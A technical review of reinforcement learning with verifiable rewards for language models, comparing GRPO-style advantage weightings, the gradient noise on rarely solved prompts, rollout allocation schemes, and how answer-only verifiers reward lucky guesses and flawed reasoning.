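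Averaged over random groups of eight, GRPO's weight never exceeds √7 on a hard prompt, and it is 1.86 at p = 0.5. So at common group sizes the division favours hard prompts only mildly. It can still affect training. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so there was no text with accidental features to learn, and progress on one prompt could not harm another.

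### Other ways to weight rare success

Several methods change the weight further. For pass/fail marks, each is equivalent to replacing the pass rate p with an objective F(p), whose derivative F′(p) is the weight. The table compares the methods for a group of eight samples with one pass. It also gives the weight at p = 0.01 divided by the weight at p = 0.5, calculated from the formulas. This ratio is more informative than the advantages because multiplying all the advantages by the same factor only acts like changing the learning rate.

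| Method | Objective per prompt | Lone pass / each failure, G = 8 | Weight ratio, very large groups | Weight ratio, G = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. GRPO | p | +0.88 / −0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | +2.65 / −0.38 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 2√p | +2.47 / −0.35 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| MaxRL | ln p | +7 / −1 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Pass@8 training | 1 − (1 − p)^8 | +8 / 0 | 119 | 119 |

None of these weights changes how often a correct sample appears, and a group with no correct samples has no effect under any of the five rules.

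**F-GRPO** weakens the groups in which success is common and leaves the rest almost alone. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, multiply GRPO's advantages by

(1 − k/G)^γ

where γ is a setting, usually 0.5. With one pass in eight, the advantages keep 94% of their size, and with seven passes they keep 35%. At p = 0.01 the factor is 0.995 in large groups, so the absolute weight on a hard prompt hardly moves. The reason for the method is that a prompt may have a common route to the right answer and a rare one. A group can contain several passes by the common route and none by the rare one, and since probabilities must add up to one, reinforcing the first can take probability from the second.

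When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with groups of eight samples, its average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.6% with F-GRPO and 37.3% with GRPO. Its pass@256 was 70.3% with F-GRPO and 64.1% with GRPO. GRPO with groups of 32 reached 70.1% pass@256, but used four times as many samples per prompt. However, the model's pass@256 was 70.5% before any training, so F-GRPO mainly prevented a loss. GRPO reached 69.2% with a lower learning rate, chosen to match F-GRPO's smaller advantages. Most of F-GRPO's gain in pass@256 over GRPO may therefore come from changing the model less, although pass@1 in the run with the lower learning rate was 37.8%, below F-GRPO's 38.6%.

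**MaxRL** replaces the pass rate with its logarithm. *Supervised* training usually maximizes the log-probability of the right answer, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to the probability of passing. The gradient of ln p is ∇p/p, so the weight is 1/p, which is 100 at p = 0.01. Dividing the policy gradient by p turns it into an average over passing rollouts only:

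∇ ln p = average score of the rollouts that pass

One can estimate this by averaging the scores of the k passes in a group, dividing by k instead of G. Subtracting the whole group's average score to reduce noise gives the advantage (R − μ)/μ and the update (1 − k/G)(S₊ − S₋). If one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +7 and each failure's is −1. The update is strongest when exactly one rollout passes, whereas GRPO's is strongest when half pass.

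A finite group cannot deliver the full weight of 1/p, because prompts without a pass contribute nothing. The actual weight is

[1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)] / p

At p = 0.01, MaxRL multiplies the gradient of p by an average of 6.8 with groups of eight and 72 with groups of 128. Extra rollouts only make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy with plain REINFORCE, but with MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to ln p.

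MaxRL's reported gains over GRPO are largest when groups are large. In a maze task with a transformer of about 3 million parameters and 128 rollouts per prompt, pass@1 was 84.4% with MaxRL and 39.6% with GRPO. On GSM8K, with a 360-million-parameter model and 128 rollouts per prompt, MaxRL reached 33.2% pass@1 and 83.4% pass@1024, compared with 29.3% and 48.8% for GRPO. MaxRL learned more slowly at first on GSM8K and overtook GRPO only after about 30 passes through the data. A test closer to common practice used Qwen3-4B-Base with 16 rollouts per prompt. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the MaxRL model solved 27, while the GRPO model and the untrained model each solved 23.

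*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also compares MaxRL with a form of F-GRPO, under the name "Power Function". With γ = 0.5, F-GRPO's factor cancels part of GRPO's denominator and leaves the advantage (R − μ)/√μ, which is the Power Function apart from a constant. MaxRL beat the Power Function by about 20% at pass@2048 on GSM8K, and matched or beat it on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base.

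**Pass@k training** maximizes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Write m for the number of attempts, since k already counts passes. The objective is 1 − (1 − p)^m, and its derivative gives the weight

m(1 − p)^(m−1)

For m = 8, the weight m(1 − p)^(m−1) is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and practically zero at p = 0.9. The factor (1 − p)^(m−1) is the chance that the other m − 1 attempts all fail, so that a single success decides the outcome. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive an unbiased estimator that weights each pass by the chance that m − 1 rollouts drawn from the rest of the group all failed. When training for pass@8 with groups of eight, the only rollout that counts is therefore a pass in a group where the other seven fail.

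*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also tested PKPO, a pass@k method, with m = 16 and 128 rollouts. On GSM8K, PKPO raised pass@1024 to 75.9%, compared with GRPO's 48.8%, and raised pass@1 slightly, to 30.7%. MaxRL reached 60.3% on pass@16, compared with PKPO's 53.6%, even though pass@16 is the quantity PKPO maximizes.

In other experiments, including some on code generation, pass@k training lowered pass@1, even though the two objectives have gradients in the same direction on any single prompt. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that the conflict arises between prompts. All prompts share the model's parameters, so a step that helps one can harm another, and pass@k training gives hard prompts most of the influence. For m = 8, an easy prompt with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.0000008 and a hard one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 7.5,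 so the hard prompt almost entirely determines the step. If the step adds one percentage point to the hard prompt's pass rate and takes two from the easy one's, average pass@8 rises by nearly four points while average pass@1 falls by half a point.

### Signal or accident

A larger weight multiplies the whole score of a passing text. None of the formulas in the table can separate the step that solved the problem from features that happened to accompany it, or a sound solution from a lucky one. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Suppose a verifier mistakenly accepts 1% of wrong answers. Then about 1% of passes are false on a prompt the model solves half the time, but about half are false on a prompt it solves 1% of the time. A weight that grows as the pass rate falls is therefore largest on the prompts where a pass is most likely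 to be false.

Accidental features of rewarded samples can cancel out when the optimizer combines many prompts, if those features differ from prompt to prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with a verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer on each prompt. The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the overall rate of such errors fixed. Training suppressed wrong answers that few prompts shared and amplified those that many shared. The threshold was roughly the model's pass rate, so a wrong answer can spread with less sharing when the model seldom succeeds. Accidental habits of style should behave similarly, though the experiment tested only answers.

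Rare correct samples carry useful information, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just two prompts, one that the model rarely solved and one that it rarely failed, and gave extra weight to the rare successes on the first and the rare failures on the second. Pass@8 on AIME 2025 rose from 16.8% to 22.2%. MaxRL also improved results on problems outside the training set, which would be unlikely if training had only reinforced answers that were correct by accident. But in a maze, any valid path is a solution however the model found it, and the mathematics tests do not show how many of the rewarded training rollouts contained sound reasoning.

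Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the 1/p weight on an arithmetic puzzle task with Qwen2.5-3B, which started at an accuracy of 0.025. It reached about 0.80 with the 1/p weight and 0.74 with GRPO. The two runs diverged only after 150 to 200 steps, when most prompts had become easy and a group of hard ones remained. The weight made no meaningful difference for models that earlier fine-tuning had already brought to an accuracy of 0.3 or 0.4. Unlike MaxRL, their version also gives every failure an advantage of −1 when the whole group fails, which may explain part of the gain over GRPO.

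Two of their other weightings suggest that extra weight on rare success does not fully explain the gain. Uniform-R gives every mixed group the same multiplier. Plateau-R does this only up to a pass rate of one half and then follows GRPO, so easy prompts count for less. Both rules give a group with one pass the same weight relative to an evenly split group, yet Plateau-R reached 0.80 and Uniform-R only 0.74. The gain must therefore depend on how the rules treat either prompts that the model has nearly mastered or groups that fail completely. F-GRPO also reduces the weight of frequent success.

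There are theoretical reasons not to raise the weight without limit. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights of the form 1/p^c, which include the plain pass rate (c = 0) and MaxRL's target (c = 1). The variance of the update grows with the square of the weight, and the best exponent depends on the performance measure and on how strongly each prompt responds to training, so 1/p is not best in general. Zhou also suggests that a method that strongly reinforces the passes it happens to sample may commit the model to them before it finds better ones. Zhou did not test this, and MaxRL's results with many attempts suggest the opposite, since its models kept more ways of reaching a correct answer than GRPO's did.

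## Why the gradient gets noisier as success gets rarer

Giving a rare success more weight scales the signal and the noise in its update equally, so the update becomes no more reliable. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the pass rate and the number of rollouts the trainer samples.

### Signal and noise on one prompt

Suppose we sample N rollouts for a prompt with pass rate p and use p as the baseline. The update is then the average of (R − p) times the score. Let Δ be the expected score of a pass minus that of a failure, and assume that passing and failing scores each have total variance v around their own means.

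1. The signal is the expected update, p(1 − p)Δ.
2. The noise is the variance around it. A rollout passes with probability p and then has weight 1 − p, or fails with probability 1 − p and then has weight −p. It therefore contributes p(1 − p)²v + (1 − p)p²v, which simplifies to p(1 − p)v. Averaging N independent rollouts divides this by N.
3. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of the signal divided by the noise:

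SNR = p²(1 − p)²|Δ|² / [p(1 − p)v / N] = N p(1 − p) |Δ|² / v

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a success rate of p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so the harder prompt needs about 25 times as many rollouts for an equally reliable update.

| Pass rate p | Rollouts needed to match 8 rollouts at p = 0.5 | Average number of passes among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 2.1 |
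| 0.01 | 202 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 2,002 | 2.0 |

On a hard prompt, most rollouts fail, so the reliability of the gradient estimate depends almost entirely on the number of passing rollouts. Two passes among 202 rollouts give about as reliable an estimate as four among eight. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, generating 202 rollouts takes about 2 million tokens each time the prompt is used.

The noise is largest when the success rate p is 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is near 0, the noise shrinks in proportion to p, but the squared signal shrinks in proportion to p², so the gradient becomes noisier relative to its signal.

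Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, connect the SNR to progress. For a step of fixed size on a sufficiently smooth objective, they show that the expected improvement is at least

½ |∇p|² (1 − 1/SNR)

so the guarantee vanishes when the SNR falls to 1. A smaller learning rate restores it, but the model then moves more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also prove, with no assumption about v, that the SNR stays below 4Np(1 − p) whenever p is under 1/4 or over 3/4. This limit arises because the number of passes varies from one sample to the next, which adds p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²|Δ|²/N to the noise. Step 2 leaves this term out. Even with v = 0, the term would limit the SNR to Np(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)², and (1 − 2p)² is greater than 1/4 in exactly that range of p. Since September 2025 the preprint has carried a notice that they are investigating an issue with it. This calculation reproduces the bound,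 so the bound should hold, but their training results may change.

### Where the assumptions fail

The factor of 25 assumes that Δ and v are the same on easy and hard prompts, and both assumptions are doubtful. If passes and failures scatter by different amounts, v₊ and v₋, then v in the formula becomes (1 − p)v₊ + pv₋, which is almost exactly v₊ on a hard prompt. When a problem has one short solution, its passes may closely resemble each other, so v₊ is small and a few passes are enough. More are needed when the model passes sometimes by luck and sometimes by sound reasoning, because v₊ is larger.

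The size of Δ can also vary. A lucky guess may differ from a failure only in its last few tokens, which makes Δ small, while a correct sample that uses a method none of the failures used makes Δ large.

The formula also assumes independent rollouts from the current model, no clipping, a known pass rate, and |Δ|² much smaller than v. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same factor p(1 − p) for GRPO with large groups. They further assume that the scores of different tokens in a rollout are uncorrelated, which is very unlikely to hold exactly for a chain of reasoning.

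### Whether a pass appears, and which one

The gradient estimated from a finite group of samples is noisy for two reasons. The group may contain no correct sample, and if it contains one, that sample is only one of many correct ones the model might have written.

A lemma in Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, isolates the noise from which pass appears. Their method, GASP, trains a model to recover after an error has entered its reasoning, and recoveries are rare at first. Given k passes in a group of G, the GRPO update is σ(S₊ − S₋). The multiplier σ scales signal and noise alike, so it cancels from their ratio:

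SNR(k) = |Δ|² / (v₊/k + v₋/(G − k))

With one pass, v₊ is not divided, and adding failures reduces only the v₋ term. If both variances equal v, the ratio becomes k(G − k)/G times |Δ|²/v. For one pass, the factor k(G − k)/G is 0.88 with eight rollouts and 0.98 with 64, and it stays below 1 however large the group is. With eight rollouts, the factor is 1.5 for two passes and 2 for four.

Li and colleagues say the ratio increases with k. With equal variances, this is true only until k reaches half the group, because beyond that point failures are rarer than correct samples. They also note that clipping and the KL penalty cannot remove the noise, since neither adds correct samples to the group.

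To include the groups without a pass, Fan and colleagues multiply the probability that a group contains both passes and failures by the square of the average σ in such groups. For groups of eight, the probability falls from 99.2% at p = 0.5 to 7.7% at p = 0.01, a factor of about 13. The average σ falls from 0.47 to 0.33, a factor of about 2 after squaring. Multiplying the two factors again gives about 25. At this group size, most of the lost reliability therefore comes from groups with no pass, and a smaller part comes from relying on a single pass in the groups that have one.

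Even when half the samples in a group pass, the group's gradient may be mostly noise, because v can be far larger than |Δ|² in long rollouts, as Fan and colleagues assume. Training then works only because the optimizer averages over many prompts and steps. A prompt that yields one pass in 13 visits gets little of that averaging.

### The dispute over small-group baselines

The calculation above used the true pass rate as its baseline. GRPO has to estimate that rate from the group of samples, and researchers disagree about how much this degrades the gradient.

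Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that it costs very little. Their main analysis leaves out the division by σ. They rewrite the update as an average over all pairs of rollouts in the group, in which each pair contributes

½ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the score and mark of rollout i. A pair with equal marks contributes nothing. Statisticians call such an average over pairs a U-statistic, and a theory from 1948 splits its error into two parts. One part equals the error of an "oracle" that knows the true pass rate. It shrinks as 1/G. The other is the price of estimating the baseline, and it shrinks as 1/G².

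For pass/fail rewards, when |Δ|² is much smaller than v, the extra variance is 1/(G − 1) of the oracle's variance. This is 14% for groups of eight and 1.6% for groups of 64, whether p is 0.01 or 0.5. The formulas in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) agree with this result, since they make the variance with a leave-one-out baseline proportional to p(1 − p)/(G − 1).

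Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, argue that groups are a poor source of baselines because the group mean is noisy, dividing by σ adds more noise, and silent groups, whose samples all get the same reward, contribute no gradient. For groups of G = 8 samples and a success rate of p = 0.1, they estimate that GRPO's variance is about 1.97 times that of their method. Silent groups account for a factor of 1.76, which would rise to about 13 at p = 0.01.

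This term overstates the problem on hard prompts. Suppose all eight rollouts fail on a prompt with pass rate p = 0.01, and the trainer knows p exactly. Each failure then has a weight of −0.01, and failures supply only 1% of the expected update. GRPO gives them a weight of zero instead, which loses almost nothing. Without the division by σ, the average over pairs already includes the silent groups, so its 14% excess is the entire loss. Hard prompts are difficult to learn from because passes are missing, and changing the baseline can't produce them.

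The single-stream method (SPO) samples one rollout per prompt and keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate in place of a group average. The estimate starts from eight rollouts of the original model, and old results are discounted faster when the model changes quickly. SPO normalizes advantages over the whole batch and picks prompts with probability proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)) + 0.05, where p̂ is the running estimate. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 is therefore picked 11 times as often as one with an estimate of zero.

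Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each training step used 2,048 prompts with one rollout each for SPO, and 256 prompts with eight rollouts each for GRPO. A majority vote over 32 answers was right on 63.8% of test problems with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The accuracy of single answers hardly differed, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO. SPO also chose its prompts by estimated difficulty and GRPO did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

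The case for single rollouts is stronger on other grounds. Zhou and colleagues show that with B prompts per batch, the total error has the form

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts. For a fixed number of rollouts BG, larger groups mean fewer prompts and a larger first term. If a good baseline were free, one rollout per prompt would be best, and SPO's running estimate comes close to providing one.

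Single rollouts also save time because none has to wait for a group to finish. In a simulation of agents with very uneven running times, Xu and Ding filled a batch of 24 rollouts in 112 seconds instead of 486 by keeping the first 24 of 48 to finish. But if successes on hard tasks take longer than failures, this rule would discard the rarest successes.

### How much one mark can tell

Information theory sets a limit that does not depend on scores or baselines. The model writes the rollout itself, so the mark is the only thing in it that comes from outside. On average, a mark carries at most

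H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.01 at p = 0.001. At p = 0.01 a pass carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014, and the average is low because nearly all rollouts fail. Eight marks carry up to 8 bits at p = 0.5 but no more than 0.65 at p = 0.01.

The hard prompt is 12 times worse measured by H(p) and 25 times worse measured by the SNR. H(p) limits how much information any learning rule could extract from a mark, while the SNR describes one way of averaging scores.

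### Measurements of gradient noise

Direct measurements confirm that these gradients are noisy, but they do not test the factor of 25. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that the SNR was much lower throughout training with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning. They also tried Muon, an optimizer that rescales the main directions of an update to equal size and so amplifies directions that contain only noise. Accuracy under GRPO collapsed to nearly zero with Muon but rose steadily with AdamW, a variant of the usual optimizer, Adam.

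Zhou and colleagues measured the gradient's error on 500 arithmetic questions for three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the tuned model with worked examples in its prompt. Groups of eight samples came close to the oracle, and groups of 32 or 64 almost matched it. The error was larger for weaker models. This comes closest to measuring error by difficulty, but it compares models instead of prompts and reports absolute error rather than error relative to the signal.

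Idealized formulas can also be far off. *Option-GRPO* (2026), a paper on code generation, derives a formula for the gain in SNR from concentrating the learning signal on a few decisions. The formula correctly predicts a gain, but the predicted size is about 4.5 times, in unsquared units, and the measured gain was about 1.5 times. The factor of 25 deserves similar caution until someone measures the SNR on prompts sorted by pass rate.

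### Larger groups

The direct response to a noisy average is to sample more. Xu and Ding calculate the cost of staying with one prompt until it has yielded at least one pass and one failure. If the first rollout passes, the trainer waits 1/(1 − p) more rollouts for a failure, and if it fails, 1/p more for a pass. The average total is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

which is 3 rollouts at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. They present this as the cost of dynamic sampling, but the version in *DAPO* moves on to a new prompt when a group is silent, so the formula applies only to a trainer that persists.

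Bay and Yearick ask how large a group must be before GRPO's expected update reaches a given share of its large-group size. They call this share the fidelity. The observed fraction of passes, k/G, scatters around p with variance p(1 − p)/G. The multiplier σ is the square root of (k/G)(1 − k/G), a curve that bends downwards, so the scatter lowers its average. A second-order expansion gives

fidelity ≈ 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

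The expansion is too optimistic for small groups and extreme pass rates, so the table gives their exact values.

| Pass rate p | G for 90% fidelity | G for 95% | G for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

Calculated exactly, the fidelity of a group of eight is 0.93 at p = 0.5, 0.54 at p = 0.05, and 0.26 at p = 0.01.

Fidelity measures the average size of the update, not its noise. Multiplying the update by a constant could make up a shortfall in fidelity, but it wouldn't improve the SNR. The shortfall on hard prompts also comes from GRPO's division by σ. Dr. GRPO omits that division, and its expected update is 1 − 1/G of its limit at every pass rate, so a group of eight reaches 88% on both easy and hard prompts.

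With a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested this trade-off by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per step, in groups of 4 to 128. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but over five runs most of the differences were not statistically significant. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the best group size was 64 at two budgets and 128 at a third. These were single runs, and all the accuracies were between 74.9% and 78.2%. A moderately large group seems safe, but the experiments do not show whether hard prompts would benefit from much larger ones.

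### Which prompts should get the extra rollouts

Adaptive allocation divides a fixed total number of rollouts unevenly among prompts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) formulates this as a decision problem in which a chosen utility determines the division. The choice of utility matters because two sensible goals lead to opposite allocations.

One way to divide rollouts among prompts is to minimize the total noise in the batch. Nguyen and colleagues do this with VIP, which predicts each prompt's pass rate from recent marks and the results on similar prompts. A prompt with pass rate p that receives n rollouts adds noise of about p(1 − p)v/n. Minimizing the sum under a fixed budget makes n proportional to √(p(1 − p)). If a prompt with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01 share 64 rollouts, the easier one gets about 53 and the harder one about 11.

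The other goal is to be equally reliable on every prompt, which requires n to be proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). The same 64 rollouts would split into about 2 for the easier prompt and 62 for the harder one.

VIP favours the medium prompt because most of the noise is there. VIP's mathematical model assumes that a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the length of its gradient, so it contains no signal to weigh against the noise. *Prompt replay* (2026) includes the signal and also favours medium prompts, on the ground that the possible improvement per step is proportional to p(1 − p). Both arguments cover only the next step and leave out what a hard prompt might be worth later, once the language model has begun to solve it.

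*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the opposite. It sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and shifts rollouts towards the bins where they appear most valuable, while keeping the average per prompt fixed at, for example, four. The better justification for giving hard prompts more rollouts is that this raises their gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. The paper's stated reason is to reduce gradient variance, which is already low in absolute terms for these prompts. With an average of four, however, even ten times as many rollouts (40) give a prompt with p = 0.01 only about a one-in-three chance of at least one pass.

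Most other schemes cut sampling short on prompts that show no success. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives fewer rollouts to prompts that repeatedly produce silent groups. Zhang and colleagues' SPEED first samples four to eight rollouts per prompt and completes the group only if the results are mixed. With eight rollouts, a prompt with a success rate of p = 0.01 passes this screen 7.7% of the time. The screen can remove many prompts, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed all 50 attempts on 34% of 1,000 prompts from the DAPO training set, and the 7B model did so on 26%. Zhang and colleagues report that training reached the same accuracy two to six times faster, though this result is subject to the notice on the preprint.

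*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed accounts of compute use. Its method, Pilot-Commit, starts with three times as many prompts as it will train on and samples a few pilot rollouts for each. It then uses the remaining rollouts on prompts with a pilot pass rate between 12.5% and 75%. With 64 rollouts per training prompt, 16 of them pilots, the method generates 96 rollouts per training prompt once the pilots for discarded prompts are included. GRPO generates 64, and dynamic sampling with the same threefold oversampling generates 192.

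The extra computation per step was worthwhile when groups were large. The table shows how many rollouts each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Model and group size | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | Dynamic sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, 64 | 1.04 million | 1.56 million | 2.70 million |
| Qwen3-14B, 64 | 2.15 million | 4.10 million | 4.92 million |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 | 0.47 million | 0.63 million | 1.26 million |
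| Qwen3-14B, 16 | 0.51 million | 0.52 million | never |

The common accuracy is usually GRPO's peak. For the 14B model with groups of 64, where the saving over GRPO is largest, it is Pilot-Commit's peak, which GRPO matched or exceeded. The savings therefore show that Pilot-Commit reaches a given accuracy sooner, but not that it reaches a higher accuracy.

Hard prompts gain little from this method. Kim and colleagues set the lower limit closer to zero than the upper limit is to one, because a prompt with rare successes may soon become useful. But in their largest setting, with 32 pilot rollouts, a prompt needs four passes to qualify. At p = 0.05 that happens 7% of the time, and at p = 0.01 about once in 3,500 visits. If only three of the 32 rollouts pass, the trainer discards all three and skips the prompt until the next epoch, even though correct samples from hard prompts are rare.

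*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of prompt selection fix the number of prompts per step and use a single learning rate. Plain GRPO might therefore achieve some of the reported gains with a different mix of prompts and rollouts or a better learning rate.

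## What the rare rewarded answers contain

Sampling more rollouts averages out random errors but not systematic ones. A verifier that checks only the final answer makes a systematic error when it rewards rollouts in which the model guessed the correct answer or reached it through invalid reasoning. These rollouts are called flawed positives, and on hard prompts they can make up most of the rollouts that pass.

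### The share of passes that are real solutions

Let s be the probability that a rollout really solves the problem, and q the probability that a rollout passes if it does not solve it. The pass rate is then

p = s + (1 − s) q

and the share of passes that are real solutions is

s / (s + (1 − s) q)

| Chance of really solving, s | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
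| 0.5 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 92% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |

When q = 1% and the model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, only one pass in eleven is genuine. Real solutions become rarer down the table, while lucky passes stay almost as common.

The same proportions determine what the policy gradient reinforces:

∇p = s · (average score of real solutions) + (1 − s) q · (average score of flawed positives)

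Sampling 1,000 rollouts instead of eight estimates this sum more precisely but does not change the two weights. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) derive the same share in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* and use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the update that comes from guessing. The formula also covers wrong answers that a faulty verifier accepts, but here the final answers are right.

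### What makes an answer easy to hit

The main influence on q is the number of plausible answers. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 training problems from MATH by the form of their answers and calculated how often a random guess of the right form would be correct:

| Form of answer | Share of problems | Chance of a lucky guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
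| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| One of a short list | 0.6% | 20% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Together these forms cover 56% of a dataset that researchers usually treat as having open-ended answers. The estimated chances of guessing correctly are probably too low, because a language model does not guess uniformly. It can favour common answers such as 0 and 1, and it can rule out negative numbers when the question asks for a count.

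Lucky guesses are a bigger problem with multiple choice, where they also make hard prompts look easier than they are. With four options, a model that solves a prompt once in 1,000 attempts and guesses at random otherwise has a pass rate of about 0.25. A filter that keeps prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would accept this one, although 99.6% of its passes are guesses.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that GRPO gives a lone pass in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, whether or not it was a guess. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing alone yields an average of four passes per group, and exactly one pass in only 5% of groups. Their concern applies more to questions with small-integer answers. If a guess passes with probability q = 4.8%, guessing alone produces exactly one pass in 37% of groups.

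A flawed positive can come from faulty reasoning as well as from a blind guess. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) reproduces a rollout on an AIME problem that asks for the sum of the elements of an unknown set. The rollout miscounts the subsets, settles on the numbers from 1 to 10 without justification and answers 55. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which also sums to 55.

Ding and colleagues also checked by hand 20 correct answers on each of three tests from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RLVR. They found flawed reasoning in four answers on AIME 2024, one on AIME 2025 and ten on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 51%. If it either solved a question or picked one of the four options at random, about 32% of its correct answers would be guesses. Half of the checked GPQA-Diamond answers had flawed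 reasoning, which suggests that faulty arguments and partial knowledge also produce correct answers, in addition to random guessing, although 20 answers are a small sample.

A model may also reach the right answer by recalling it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it, and links these jumps to recall. The link is a correlation, and in some cases the model may have guessed the answer instead.

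Some developers remove guessable questions before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing questions that are yes/no or multiple-choice, that offer a short list of candidates in their wording, that have few possible answers (such as the rank of a matrix), or whose answer is unusually common in the dataset. The developers also removed broken questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly by assuming something unstated.

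### Blind grading of rare successes

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess is right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Over thousands of rollouts, a model can therefore get some correct answers by chance on a problem it cannot solve. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B on MATH problems with an unrelated wrong solution in each prompt. Deng then sampled 4,096 rollouts per problem on 90 AIME problems from this model and from three comparison models. Blind guessing would give each model about four correct answers per problem.

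Deng then collected every correct rollout from problems that the trained model solved and at least one comparison model never did, or the reverse. Two other language models graded these 239 rollouts independently, without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 228, and Deng settled the other 11 with a further model review and by hand. An essential step was wrong in 231 rollouts (96.7%), and the remaining eight contained valid reasoning.

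This rate doesn't apply to correct AIME answers in general, because Deng selected problems near the limit of what these models can do, where correct answers are also rarest. On a dice problem, for example, the original Mathstral gave the right answer in six of 4,096 attempts, close to the four expected from guessing, and all six solutions were unsound.

One of the graded rollouts counts triples of numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. It includes the claim that x³ and x always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for x = 2. Later it multiplies 27 by 545 and gets 14,735 instead of 14,715, and this error produces the correct last three digits, 735. The trained model's six correct answers to this problem, all reached through unsound reasoning, gave it an average pass@1024 of 84.4%, compared with zero for the original model.

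Wrong reasoning can also reach the right answer far more often than chance. On a problem about divisors, a model trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO gave the right answer in 157 of 4,096 rollouts. A single judge found the reasoning unsound in 151 of these. Those 151 make up 3.7% of all rollouts, 37 times the rate of uniform guessing.

### Whether training corrects the mixture

Although the verifier cannot distinguish a flawed positive from a real solution, sound reasoning passes more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that this is enough for GRPO to favour sound reasoning on average. If sound reasoning always yields the right answer and groups are very large, the average advantages are

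sound reasoning: (1 − s)(1 − q) / σ

unsound reasoning: −s(1 − q) / σ

where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The first is always positive and the second always negative. The theorem also holds when sound reasoning sometimes ends in a wrong answer, as long as it still passes more often than unsound reasoning.

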